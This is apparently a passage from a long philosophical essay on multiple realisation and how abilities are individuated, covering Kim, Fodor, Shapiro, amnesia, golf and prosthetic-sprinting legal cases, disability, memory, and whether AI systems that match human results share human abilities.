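
Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argues that if mental states are multiply realisable, they aren't proper scientific kinds. He doesn't dispute that they are multiply realisable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* says he "stood the argument on its head".

His model is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of green samples seemed to confirm "Jade is green" as a law, but we then checked the records and found that every sample was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. "Jade is green" would then fail a test that laws are supposed to pass, which philosophers call projectibility. A statement that Fs are G is projectible if finding that some Fs are G gives us more reason to expect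 the next F to be G.

Kim shows why we can't generalize from examples to just any kind they belong to. Every green emerald is also a green member of the class of emeralds and strawberries. If green emeralds confirmed that everything in that class is green, they would also confirm that strawberries are green. Although any kind can be divided in two, as emeralds can be into African emeralds and all others, Kim argues that this is a problem only when the two parts are so unlike that findings about one have no bearing on the other. African emeralds and other emeralds are alike in the ways that matter.

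He thinks pain is like jade. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If this is true because of how human brains are wired, it gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work differently.

Kim also has an argument that doesn't depend on evidence. He holds that sciences sort things into kinds by their causal powers, and that any particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. So if the states that realise pain in humans and in Martians have different powers, human pain and Martian pain are different scientific kinds. Instead of one psychology, we would have one for each type of physical structure. We could keep the word "pain", as we kept "jade", but it would express a concept that we apply by shared criteria and wouldn't name a kind.

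This reasoning seems to apply to abilities. Suppose Ann and Beth both use the wrapping method, but Beth had to relearn it after a stroke. On Kim's view, both can tie their shoes, but a scientist should treat Ann's ability and Beth's as two different abilities.

Whether that is right depends on the finding. If a drug that acts on one brain region makes Ann clumsy with her laces, we can't infer that it will do the same to Beth. But if we discover that Ann's bows slip when she wraps the lace in the wrong direction, we should expect the same of Beth, because the result depends on the knot and not on the brain. That finding wouldn't apply to someone who ties a bow without wrapping the lace. A finding that wet bows are hard to undo would apply to anyone's bow, whatever method they used to tie it.

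Kim assumes that psychological regularities hold because of regularities in the realisers. That fits the finding about the drug but fits the slipping bows much less well. Ann's brain explains why her fingers move as they do, but any other brain that moved them the same way would produce the same bad knot.

### What economics would lose

Fodor considered splitting kinds by their realisers in 1974, long before Kim proposed it. He accepted that we could do it and that it would have an advantage, because the laws of psychology and economics would have no exceptions if the laws of physics have none. But he thought we would lose the generalisations we wanted those sciences for. Economists would need separate versions of Gresham's law for beads, banknotes and cheques, and couldn't say what happens in monetary systems in general.

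Fodor therefore preferred to keep the broad kinds and the laws about them, even though those laws have exceptions. Suppose it is a psychological law that thirsty people look for water. Many different brain states realise thirst, and most of them lead to some brain state that produces a search for water. If one of them doesn't, the person in that state is an exception to the law, and neurology can explain why.

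Kim would say that this assumes what he denies, that evidence about one realiser is also evidence about the others. But money shows how it can be. People hoard good coins because they expect them to keep their value, and that reason applies equally to good banknotes. So before observing any banknotes, we have some reason to expect people to treat them as they treat coins. We have no such reason to expect nephrite to share jadeite's colour.

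This shows that a kind can have realisers with nothing physical in common and still support predictions, but not that pain or shoe-tying is like money. Fodor always presented this as an empirical question, and McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, also denies that multiple realisability disqualifies psychological kinds from being scientific ones. A deeper puzzle is why such different things should ever obey the same law. Loewer (2009) says in *Why is there anything except physics?* that Fodor asked the title question while defending his view against Kim.

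### Steel and aluminium corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one are not different realisations of the power to remove corks, because the choice of metal does not affect how they remove a cork. A waiter's corkscrew, which braces one lever against the rim of the bottle, and a winged corkscrew, which has two geared arms, do count as different realisations because they work on different mechanical principles.

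Shapiro posed a dilemma about multiple realisation. If two realisers differ only in ways that don't affect what they do, they aren't really a case of multiple realisation. If they differ in ways that do affect it, they are, but they may share little except the result we used to group them. All corkscrews remove corks, for example, but that is true by definition and no basis for a science. *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* describes Shapiro as wanting to protect biology, psychology and the social sciences from the consequences of denying that multiple realisation is widespread.

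The first half of the dilemma is convincing, because if a difference in metal made a different ability, so would a coat of paint. It also suggests that many of the differences in mechanism that do matter are differences in means. The waiter's corkscrew and the winged one take different steps to get the cork out, so they already have different abilities under the ends-and-means criterion. The steel and aluminium corkscrews take the same steps, and they have the same ability under both criteria.

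The second half is too pessimistic, because realisers can differ in one way that matters and still be alike in others. An old cork tends to crumble when someone drives a screw into it, whether they use a waiter's corkscrew or a winged one. This doesn't apply to a cork puller with two thin blades that slide down between the cork and the glass. So the two corkscrews have something in common that isn't true by definition, because they share part of their means.

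### The eye of an octopus

In a 2016 book, Polger and Shapiro developed this idea into a more exact test, which they used to argue that multiple realisation is less common in the cognitive sciences than most philosophers believe. For two things to be genuine examples of it, they must meet four conditions:

1. One way of classifying things puts them in the same kind.
2. Another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds.
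3. The features that separate them under the second classification are among those that put them together under the first.
4. The difference between them is not just the sort of variation that the first classification already allows within the kind.

The third condition excludes the steel and aluminium corkscrews, because being made of steel isn't part of what makes something a corkscrew. The fourth excludes ordinary individual differences, such as one corkscrew being slightly stiffer than another.

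The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates are a useful test because they look similar. Putnam called them "virtually identical structures", although they evolved from different kinds of cells. He mentioned them as a point against his own view. If evolution can produce the same eye twice, perhaps it always produces the same brain state for pain.

Both eyes meet the first condition, because each has a single lens that casts an image on a retina. They also meet the second. In a vertebrate's eye, the light-sensitive cells point away from the light and the nerve fibres run in front of them, leaving a blind spot where the fibres exit through the retina. In an octopus's eye, the cells point towards the light and there is no blind spot.

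Whether they meet the third condition depends on what we group them as. If we group them as devices that cast an image through a lens, it doesn't matter which way the cells behind the image point, so the eyes are like the two metals. If we group them as detectors of light, the cells matter because they do the detecting. When light strikes them, the voltage across the cell membrane becomes more negative in a vertebrate's rods and cones and less negative in an octopus's cells. This difference is relevant to how they detect light, so it meets the third condition.

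The fourth condition matters for focusing. A human eye focuses by changing the shape of its lens, while an octopus's eye moves the lens back and forth. A biologist who studies single-lens eyes may treat this seemingly relevant difference as ordinary variation within the kind, because most fish also focus by moving the lens, and fish are vertebrates. An insect's compound eye, which has many small units, each with its own lens, is a clearer example of another way to form an image.

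So we can't say whether the two eyes are different realisers until we say what ability they are supposed to realise. Whether something counts as a means or as part of a realiser also depends on the ability in question. An octopus's eye focuses partly by moving its lens, so that movement is a means for the eye. But if we are asking how the whole octopus finds a crab, searching a crevice may be one of the steps, while the lens movement is part of the mechanism that lets the octopus see.

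### How finely should we compare?

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that philosophers had been comparing minds and brains at different levels of detail. We say that a human and an octopus are both hungry, ignoring differences in what they eat, how they look for it and when they stop, but we count every difference between their brains. If we used the same level of detail for both, the mismatch might disappear. With fine descriptions, we might find two kinds of hunger to go with the two kinds of brain state, and with coarse ones, we might find a brain state that the two animals share.

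This is a good objection to the argument from octopuses, but it doesn't prove that psychology and neuroscience will always match when we use the same level of detail. Polger and Shapiro trace a similar idea to Berent Enç, who argued in 1983 that the two sciences influence each other so much that their kinds will almost certainly end up covering the same cases. That is a prediction about future research, and it might be wrong.

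Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, think the evidence already counts against it. They argue that multiple realisation occurs within our own species, and even within one person. On their account, lower-level properties realise a higher-level property if together they give a thing the powers that define the higher-level property. For example, the protein molecules that make up an ion channel in a nerve cell change position when the electric charge nearby changes, and together they form a gate that lets potassium through and blocks other ions. No single molecule has this power, but the channel has it because of the molecules' properties. Different sets of properties could give the same power, which would then be multiply realised.

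Their main evidence comes from V1, a brain area that handles the early stages of vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel moved fine electrodes through V1 and recorded which part of the visual field each cell responded to. These parts were scattered around a central location, and the scatter differed between animals of the same species. Later researchers used sensitive cameras to see which patches of a macaque's V1 responded to lines at particular angles. They found some patterns, such as pinwheels, in every animal, but the details differed. Other researchers have watched single nerve cells in adult animals for months. The cells' overall structure stayed much the same, but a few of the tiny spines that receive signals from other cells appeared or disappeared, and others changed size.

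These findings show that brains vary, but Aizawa and Gillett admit that nobody has yet traced the variations to differences in the cells' causal powers, and from there to a particular mental capacity. Until someone does, Shapiro could say that the scattered cells and changing spines are like steel and aluminium. Aizawa and Gillett can answer that their account requires only that different properties produce the same power, even if the differences seem unimportant from a higher level. To that extent, the two sides mean different things by "a different realiser".

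Language after brain damage is better evidence. Aizawa and Gillett report that Ned Block and Fodor pointed out in 1972 that most right-handed people rely on the left half of the brain for language, but the right half can take over if the left is damaged. This is a large change in what produces the ability, yet we would normally call it the same ability. But Block and Fodor added that the two halves might share a neurological property that explains why both can support language.

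If we split abilities by realiser and counted every small change in the brain as a new realiser, a practised adult would get a new ability to tie her shoes every few months without doing anything differently. Kim accepts that a person's realisers can change during their life, and that each person might in principle need their own psychology. He thinks separate psychologies aren't needed in practice because members of a species are alike enough for neuroscientists to find mechanisms that most of them share. But then we need a way to decide which differences between mechanisms are big enough to count, as we did with the blacksmith's hammer blows.

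### A man who learned without remembering

Neuroscientists sometimes divide a capacity because of what they learn about its mechanisms. The best-known example involves Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and remember much of his earlier life, but he hardly ever formed lasting memories of new events.

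The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. This is very difficult at first because the mirror reverses some movements. H.M. improved over three days of practice, as other people do, but he didn't remember practising. Psychologists had often written about memory as if it were one capacity. Cases like his persuaded them to distinguish memory for facts and events from the kind used in learning a skill.

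Remembering that you practised and getting better with practice are different ends, so even the ends-only criterion counts them as two abilities, without appealing to a difference in mechanism. H.M. could get better with practice but couldn't remember having practised. His case led people to stop assuming that anyone who could do one could do the other.

The mechanism still mattered. H.M.'s operation took away his ability to remember new events but spared his ability to learn new skills, which was strong evidence that the two don't depend on a single store of memories. Before then, someone could reasonably have thought that they did, and that damage to the store would affect both equally. Doctors also learned that other patients with similar damage might be able to learn new skills even if they couldn't remember the lessons.

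In the relearned shoe-tying case, by contrast, Ann and Beth tie the same bow in the same way, and neither can do anything with her laces that the other can't. Since both achieve the same thing, a neurologist could distinguish their abilities only by the difference between their brains.

### Lumping and splitting

The H.M. case suggests a rule for neuroscience. Under this rule, neuroscientists should split a supposed capacity if it depends on two distinct mechanisms, and treat two supposed capacities as one if they depend on the same mechanism. The philosopher Carl Craver has argued that the rule isn't enough on its own, because to apply it we have to decide when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. He thinks these decisions depend partly on what we are trying to explain.

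A physiologist and a surgeon can classify a person's two kidneys differently without either being mistaken. A physiologist explaining how the body filters blood will treat them as two examples of a single mechanism and describe it once. A surgeon deciding whether somebody can safely donate a kidney has to consider them separately, because one can fail while the other goes on working and she needs to know how each is doing.

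Even if our purposes help to decide how many mechanisms there are, the number of abilities isn't arbitrary, because once we have chosen a purpose, some answers serve it better than others. If we treat memory as a single capacity that H.M. has lost, we will wrongly predict that he won't get better at a new skill, and no change in our interests would make that prediction true. Similarly, the surgeon can't make a failed kidney work by counting it together with a healthy one.

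Craver's argument does rule out a single count of abilities that is correct for every purpose. Polger and Shapiro worry that multiple realisation should be a fact about the world, and this worry is easier to answer if we separate the facts from the count. Ann and Beth make the same movements using different parts of the brain, and both the similarity and the difference are facts about the world. Which of these facts we use to say whether they have the same ability depends on our purpose.

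A teacher can give Ann and Beth the same written instructions for the wrapping method and expect the same bow from both. But a doctor predicting whether damage to a particular part of the brain will stop them tying their shoes would be unwise to assume that what is true of Ann is also true of Beth.

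## Are there abilities whose means cannot be replaced?

Ann could give up the wrapping method, learn to make two loops, and still be able to tie her shoes. A golfer has less freedom in how she gets the ball into the hole. If she carries it there and drops it in, the ball is where she wanted it, but she hasn't played the hole.

Bernard Suits used golf to explain what games are in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Anyone who simply wanted a small ball in a hole would put it there by hand. A golfer stands hundreds of yards away and hits it with a stick, because otherwise there would be no game. Suits summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts:

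- The player tries to bring about a state of affairs that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as the ball being in the hole.
- She uses only means that the rules permit.
- The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
- She accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

Suits called the state of affairs in the first part the prelusory goal, and distinguished it from winning, which requires following the rules. A golfer who puts the ball in the hole by hand achieves the prelusory goal but can't win that way. So hands and clubs are alternative means of getting the ball into the hole, but only clubs are a means of winning at golf.

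Even so, games leave many means open. Golfers choose which club to use, and some putt left-handed. It isn't always obvious which restrictions belong to the game, and in 2001 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether walking the course was an essential part of tournament golf.

### Walking the course

Casey Martin was a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder that had wasted his right leg. Walking a course caused him great pain and could have led to a blood clot or a broken shin. He asked the PGA Tour, which runs the leading professional tournaments in the United States, to let him use a golf cart during the last stage of its qualifying competition. The Tour refused. Martin sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable modifications for disabled people, unless these would "fundamentally alter the nature" of what they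 offer.

As Monaghan (2002) explains in *Title III of the ADA Allows a Qualified Disabled Entrant to Use*, the Tour accepted that a cart was a reasonable modification for Martin. However, it argued that walking tires players, that the best golfers have to make their shots while tired, and that a cart would therefore change what its tournaments test. A federal appeals court had accepted similar reasoning in 2000 in a case brought by another golfer, Ford Olinger.

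The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Martin. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the essence of golf "has been shotmaking", according to the Los Angeles Times report *High Court Lets Disabled Golfer Martin Use Cart* (2001). He noted that the general Rules of Golf don't forbid carts, and that the Tour itself allowed them in its senior competition and in the early stages of qualifying. An expert had testified that walking eighteen holes uses about 500 calories over several hours, less than a Big Mac provides.

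Stevens also relied on the trial court's finding that Martin got more tired with a cart than other players did without one. This argument would work even if fatigue were essential. If the walking rule is meant to tire players, Martin met that purpose by other means. The majority in effect applied the ends-only criterion to the rule itself.

In a dissent joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that games have no object except amusement, so all their rules are arbitrary and a court can't identify some as essential. He said that golf courses have eighteen holes and baseball's bases are ninety feet apart only because of tradition and the insistence of the governing bodies. He thought the Tour was entitled to decide whether Martin had to walk, but he didn't say that it should make him.

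Suits's definition partly supports Scalia. Hitting the ball isn't a better way of getting it into the hole than carrying it, so we can't defend the rule against carrying by appealing to the prelusory goal. But rules can all be arbitrary in this sense without all being equally central. Letting players throw the ball would remove the shots, while letting them ride to it leaves every shot to play, since the ball stays where it landed.

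That wouldn't be true of every sport in which competitors travel between shots. Biathletes ski between shooting ranges, and part of the challenge is to shoot straight while out of breath. Someone who went from range to range on a snowmobile would fire at the same targets but wouldn't be doing biathlon. The PGA Tour could presumably have founded a sport like that, with walking as part of the contest, but the majority's evidence, especially the Tour's own use of carts, suggests that it hadn't.

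### Running on blades

Oscar Pistorius, a South African sprinter who had lost both legs below the knee, ran on carbon-fibre blades. In 2007 the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF), now called World Athletics, banned technical aids with springs, wheels or anything else that gave the user an advantage. It commissioned a study of Pistorius by the biomechanics researcher Gert-Peter Brüggemann, and in January 2008 it ruled him ineligible. Its council concluded that his blades had a mechanical advantage of more than 30 per cent over a healthy ankle.

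Pistorius appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, an international tribunal for sporting disputes, and won in May 2008. The panel held that the IAAF had to show an overall advantage. Even if a blade returns more energy than an ankle, the runner may not have an advantage over the whole race. Brüggemann had tested Pistorius only at speed on the straight, which left out the start and the acceleration, where blades are a handicap.

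Weyand, Bundle and colleagues (2009), in *The fastest runner on artificial legs*, compared Pistorius with runners who had intact legs. Before testing him, they decided to call him dissimilar if he was at least two standard deviations from the other runners' average. A standard deviation measures how much the members of a group vary. For endurance, they used a similar limit on how far his speeds could differ from a prediction.

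They first measured his oxygen use at slow, steady speeds, which was 174.9 millilitres per kilogram of body weight for each kilometre. This was 3.8 per cent less than the average for elite distance runners and 6.7 per cent less than for distance runners a level below, both within the limit. But it was 17 per cent, or 2.7 standard deviations, less than the average for four 400-metre specialists.

For endurance, Weyand and colleagues used a formula that predicts how fast someone can run for a given time:

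speed = a + (b − a) × e^(−0.013t)

Here *a* is the slowest speed at which the runner uses oxygen at the maximum rate, *b* is his top speed, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. For Pistorius, *a* was 5.0 metres per second and *b* was 10.8. The formula predicts about 6.8 metres per second for a run of 89.5 seconds, and he ran at 6.6. The researchers had expected him to beat the predictions, because carbon fibre doesn't tire as muscle does. But over six all-out runs, his speeds differed from the predictions by an average of 2.2 per cent, about the same as for other runners.

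They compared his stride with those of four sprinters with similar top speeds, and were surprised to find that it differed.

| At 10 metres per second | Pistorius | Sprinters with intact legs |
|---|---|---|
| Time each foot is on the ground | 0.113 s | 0.099 s |
| Time in the air between steps | 0.092 s | 0.140 s |
| Time to swing a leg forward | 0.293 s | 0.371 s |
| Average upward force on the foot, in body weights | 1.79 | 2.32 |

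All these differences exceed three standard deviations, and they are connected. Averaged over a whole stride, the upward force on a runner has to equal his weight. Pistorius had a foot on the ground for about 55 per cent of the time and the others for about 41 per cent, so he could push less hard and still stay up. His light blades also let him bring each leg forward sooner. At top speed he took shorter, quicker strides. He took 2.56 a second of 4.22 metres each, while the others took 2.21 a second of 4.86 metres each, which gives almost the same speed.

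Weyand and colleagues concluded that running on blades is "physiologically similar but mechanically different". "Similar" seems too strong, because the only amputee they tested fell outside their own limit on oxygen use when compared with 400-metre runners, the group most like him. The law firm that represented him also paid for his travel and that of several of the researchers. But the mechanical result is clear. The blades are part of what realises his ability to run, and they go with a difference in his means, which is how he takes each step. Those means depended on his speed, since at a jog his stride was hardly different from anyone else's.

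The researchers soon disagreed about how much the stride helped him. In 2010 Peter Weyand and Matthew Bundle calculated how fast Pistorius would run if he pushed on the ground with the same force for the same time, but had a typical sprinter's leg swing and travelled a typical distance while each foot was down. His top speed would fall to 8.3 metres per second, and his time for 400 metres from a running start would rise from 49.8 seconds to 61.7. Kram, Grabowski and colleagues (2010), a group that included Weyand and Bundle's other five co-authors, called this absurd, since almost any schoolboy athlete can run 400 metres in under a minute. They thought it equally plausible that Pistorius had learned to swing his legs quickly because the blades stopped him from pushing hard. If so, a calculation that removes the quick swing but keeps the weak push can't show how much the swing helped him,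 because with biological legs he would have had neither.

### A sprinter compared with himself

The same difficulty decided the case of Blake Leeper, an American who also runs on two blades. By then the rule had changed to allow a mechanical aid only if the athlete proved that it gave him no "overall competitive advantage over an athlete not using such aid". In *CAS 2020/A/6807 Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport struck down the part that put the burden of proof on the athlete, but found that the IAAF had proved an advantage.

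The panel compared Leeper's running on blades with how he would have run on biological legs. The experts agreed that the blades slowed his start by between half a second and 1.41 seconds. Leeper's expert, Alena Grabowski, added 0.4 seconds for the bends and estimated that the blades slowed him by a total of 1.81 seconds. His best time was 44.38 seconds, so by her estimate he would have run 42.57 with biological legs, almost half a second faster than the world record. The panel thought it unlikely that he would have been the fastest sprinter in history, and looked for something that made up for the slow start.

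The panel based its ruling on Leeper's height. He stood 189.2 centimetres tall on his blades, but a rule in disabled athletics, which uses the rest of an athlete's body to estimate how tall he could have been, would have allowed him 174.4. Longer legs carry a runner further while each foot is on the ground. Weyand and Bundle, now experts for the IAAF, estimated that blades 15 centimetres shorter would add about eight seconds to his time. The panel accepted that he was running several seconds faster than he could have on biological legs, though it acknowledged that any such comparison was an informed estimate. Its ruling applied only to these blades, not to running blades in general.

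The IAAF and the two panels applied different tests. In 2008 the IAAF compared individual parts, a blade and an ankle. The panel in Pistorius's case treated the end as a fast time over the whole race, and asked whether the blades helped him achieve it. The Leeper panel considered the same end but limited how much the means could contribute. Barristers at Littleton Chambers read the rule as allowing an athlete to remove the disadvantage of an amputation but not to gain anything more.

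Whether running blades appear to give an advantage depends heavily on the comparison used. Beck, Taboga and Grabowski (2022), in *Sprinting with prosthetic versus biological legs*, reported that no runner with two blades had outdone non-amputees on any measure of 400-metre performance. Weyand, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Artificially long legs directly enhance long sprint running performance*, objected that this standard would show an advantage only if someone on blades beat the best runner without them. Blades could therefore make a good runner excellent without counting as an advantage. Connick, Beckman and Tweedy (2023), in *Sprinting with bilateral transtibial running-specific prostheses versus biological limbs*, added that the data came from a case study with no experimental control.

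The dispute was about fairness, and nobody needed to claim that Pistorius and Leeper weren't running. The best wheelchair racers finish a marathon well ahead of the best runners, yet no one thinks they hold the record for running it. Apparently someone can run with the lower half of both legs replaced, while spending less time in the air and pushing less hard against the ground, but can't run on wheels.

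### Getting to the same places

Outside sport, there may be no reason to insist on running or walking. The philosophers of disability Ron Amundson, in *Against Normal Function* (2000), and Anita Silvers distinguish a person's level of functioning, or how well she does something, from her mode of functioning, or the way she does it. Suppose a wheelchair user and a walker live in the same street and work in the same building. If both get to work in ten minutes and can reach every room they need, they have the same level of mobility but different modes.

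Amundson criticised the idea that biology sets a normal way for humans to function and that people who depart from it are worse off for that reason. He thought much of their disadvantage came from social judgements about which modes of functioning are acceptable. If an architect puts in stairs but no ramp, a wheelchair user's level of mobility falls, although nothing about her has changed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists hope to explain disability in terms of ability. To do so, they would have to choose between Millikan's criteria. The wheelchair user has the same ability to get around as her neighbour if only ends count. If means count too, she lacks one of his abilities and he probably lacks one of hers, since steering a wheelchair over a kerb takes practice.

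One objection is that some modes matter in themselves. A feeding tube can nourish a person as well as meals do, but most people would be sorry to give up eating. Someone who loves walking on a beach may not feel that a beach wheelchair makes up for no longer being able to walk there, even if the chair takes her just as far. Unusual modes can matter in this way too. Many deaf people value signing for its own sake, and wouldn't think that a speech-to-text device had replaced it.

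Amundson and Silvers can accept this, because a person may value one mode of doing something even if it isn't the only one. The beach walker can reasonably miss walking, but she would be wrong to infer that a wheelchair user can't get to the end of the beach. We could also say that the feeding tube achieves only one of the purposes of eating, since it nourishes people but gives them nothing to taste.

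### Remembering and being told

Remembering is harder to separate from the way it happens. Suppose a woman sees a car crash and describes it to a friend. Later, a head injury erases everything she had retained of it, and the friend repeats her description to her. In time she forgets that he did so, but she can still describe the crash accurately. It seems wrong to say that she remembers the crash.

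C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher discussed a case of this kind in *Remembering* (1966). In their view, an accurate account of a past experience isn't enough for memory, because a hypnotist could plant a story in the speaker's mind that happened to match her past. The experience must also help to cause the account. Even that isn't enough, since the crash helped to cause what the woman says, through her friend. Martin and Deutscher therefore required that the experience leave a trace in the person and that the trace help to produce the account.

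They also thought that a painter could be remembering a farmyard while believing he had invented it. In their example, people who knew the painter as a child recognise the scene as a place he once saw. So someone can remember without knowing it, if the picture comes from the experience in the right way, and can sincerely claim to remember without doing so.

When a police officer asks about the crash, the woman with the head injury may do exactly what an ordinary witness does, which is to think back and answer. Her answer differs from the witness's in where it came from, and she can't detect that difference. So the requirement isn't quite about means, if means are the steps a person takes. We can call this a difference in means only if we count everything from the crash to her answer.

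Kourken Michaelian denies that remembering needs such a history. In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), he argues that remembering an event is imagining it as part of one's own past, using a system that does this reliably. The information needn't come from the original experience. He draws on psychologists' evidence that people reconstruct past events when they remember them, and often include things they learned later. On this account, the woman may remember the crash.

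But the origin of an account affects what we can infer from it. Suppose the friend misheard her and told her the car was blue when it was green. Both now say it was blue. A police officer who took them for two witnesses would think each confirmed the other, when both are repeating the friend's mistake. Even if psychologists decided to use "remember" in Michaelian's way, the officer would still need to know which people had retained information from the crash itself.

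### Putting the means into the end

Someone who prefers the ends-only criterion can handle all these cases by making the required means part of the end, as the teacher who insists on the two-loop method does. The end of golf is then to get the ball into the hole by permitted strokes, and the end of remembering is to give an account that comes from one's own experience. In general, asking whether two people both reach an end E by means M always gives the same answer as asking whether they both reach the end "E by M", so the ends-and-means criterion may seem unnecessary.

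This argument is sound, but it settles less than it seems to. M is part of the end only if reaching E without M wouldn't count as a success. That was what the PGA Tour and Martin disagreed about. They could have agreed that the end was to complete the course by permitted means and still disagreed about whether riding was one of them.

The ends-only criterion also loses its main convenience if ends include their means, because we can no longer judge success by looking at the result, as we can with a plain end such as a tied shoe. A transcript of what the woman said about the crash won't show whether she remembered it, just as a photograph of a ball in a hole won't show whether somebody played golf.

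Whether an ability's means can be replaced depends on what a word such as "run" or "remember" names. Annette Baier contrasts wading with getting one's feet wet, and running differs from travelling in a similar way. Travelling can be done by any method, whereas running can be done on carbon-fibre blades but not on wheels. We can test a word by changing the means, keeping the result the same and asking whether the word still applies.

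Such tests don't give permanent answers, because people change what they require. Sailing once required sails, but cruise ships with engines now sail too, and people dial numbers on telephones that have no dial. Passengers cared about arriving and callers cared about getting through, so when a new means worked as well as the old one, they kept the word and dropped the requirement. Golfers couldn't accept carrying the ball as a new means of playing, because they would have no game left. The police officer couldn't ignore where a witness's account came from either, whatever word he used for it. It is less clear what "intelligent" requires. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in a stored table, and he declined to call it intelligent.

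## Does an AI system that gets the same results have the same ability?

Block's machine is an extreme case of a question that arises about any AI system. Suppose a program adds numbers, holds a conversation or works out what somebody believes, and does it as well as a person. Researchers would say that the program has a capability, their usual word for an AI model's ability, which doesn't imply that the model is an agent. Is it the same ability that the person has? There are three common answers:

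- Yes, because only the results matter.
- Only if the program works in the way people do.
- Only if the program's way of working is general enough, whether or not people work that way.

Under the ends-only criterion, an AI system that gets the same results as a person has the same ability. The ends-and-means criterion, with human means as the standard, also requires the system to work as people do. Requiring generality is a compromise that rules out memorising the answers to a test but allows a program that adds in binary to share an ability with a schoolchild.

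### A machine that looks up its replies

In Block's thought experiment, programmers store every sensible conversation up to some maximum length in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies always make sense because the programmers stored only conversations that do. But the machine only matches strings of letters, and Block thought this meant it was not intelligent. If he is right, something could converse as well as a person and still lack intelligence because of how it produces its replies.

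One reply is that nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ were a sensible conversation, the programmers would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ of them, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, who only needs the machine to be possible in principle. But conversation can still be good evidence of intelligence in practice, since nothing we talk to could be working from such a table.

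Another reply is that the conversation shows the programmers' intelligence, just as a witty letter shows its writer's wit. That seems true, and Block can agree, because it doesn't imply that the machine itself is intelligent.

A more direct reply is that the machine is intelligent. On this view, we are reluctant to say so because we imagine something like a phrase book, which soon runs out, whereas the full table has a reply to anything. But the table only covers conversations up to a maximum length. A person could carry on past that point, so the machine doesn't get quite the same results.

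Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't look up their responses in a table as Block's machine does. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can respond to sentences nobody has written before. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) draws this contrast but denies that the models are true users of language, because they have no intention to communicate and no experience of what the words are about. So showing that a system doesn't use a table won't satisfy everyone who thinks it matters how a system gets its results.

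### Two ways to store addition

Addition lets us compare looking up an answer with calculating it more exactly. There are 10¹⁰ whole numbers of up to ten digits, counting zero, so a table of the sums of all pairs needs 10²⁰ entries. A computer that filled in a billion entries a second would take about 3,170 years to complete it.

A schoolchild needs to remember much less. To add 478 and 256, she starts on the right. She adds 8 and 6 to get 14, writes 4 and carries 1. She adds 7, 5 and the carried 1 to get 13, writes 3 and carries 1. Then she adds 4, 2 and the carried 1 to get 7, so the answer is 734. She only has to remember the sum of any two digits, with or without a carried 1. That is a table of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, and she uses it ten times to add two ten-digit numbers.

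So column addition also involves looking things up. The child stores fewer answers than the full table contains and uses each more often. Other methods fall in between, such as adding two digits at a time, which would require her to know sums like 78 + 56.

| Digits added at a time | Entries in the table | Times used for ten-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 billion | 2 |
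| 10 | 10²⁰ (no carried 1 needed) | 1 |

We can also use a smaller table and more steps. In binary, the table has eight entries, and adding two numbers of this size takes up to 34 steps. A lookup table and a procedure differ in degree, because there is no point between them where looking up ends and calculating begins, just as no stack of exam papers marked the point where Blass's mergesort became insertion sort.

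Column addition works for numbers of any length, while the full table stops at ten digits. This difference comes from carrying, which lets the result of one step affect the next, and not from having a small table. A person who knew the 20 billion sums of five-digit numbers could also add numbers of any length by carrying, five digits at a time. A table that we use only once covers a fixed range, however large we make it.

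Reusing the same entry also changes the pattern of mistakes. If a child believes that 8 and 6 make 15, she will get a sum wrong whenever an 8 stands above a 6, which happens in about 9.6 per cent of all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits. A single wrong entry in the full table makes only one of the 10²⁰ sums wrong.

Results can therefore tell us something about how a system achieves them. A program that had stored a trillion sums would have the answer to only one pair in a hundred million. If it correctly adds even a few pairs chosen at random, it almost certainly isn't relying on those stored sums alone but has some method that needs less storage, though the answers don't show which one.

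### Getting 57 for the wrong reason

A system can also get the right answer in a way that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Suppose someone tells a language model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks it for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but we wouldn't take this as evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin give this example in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They want an account of capabilities that excludes such coincidences.

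They adapt the conditional analysis of ability by replacing its condition about trying with one about the best explanation of the model's output, since a language model may not literally try to do anything. On their account, a model has the capability to add if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably adds correctly when the best explanation of its output is that it is "directed at" adding. Background conditions include the wording of the request and the procedure for choosing each next word from the likely ones.

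To find out whether an output is directed at adding, Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the request in two ways:

- Change something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24. The answer should change.
- Change something that doesn't matter, such as replacing "+" with "plus". The answer should stay the same.

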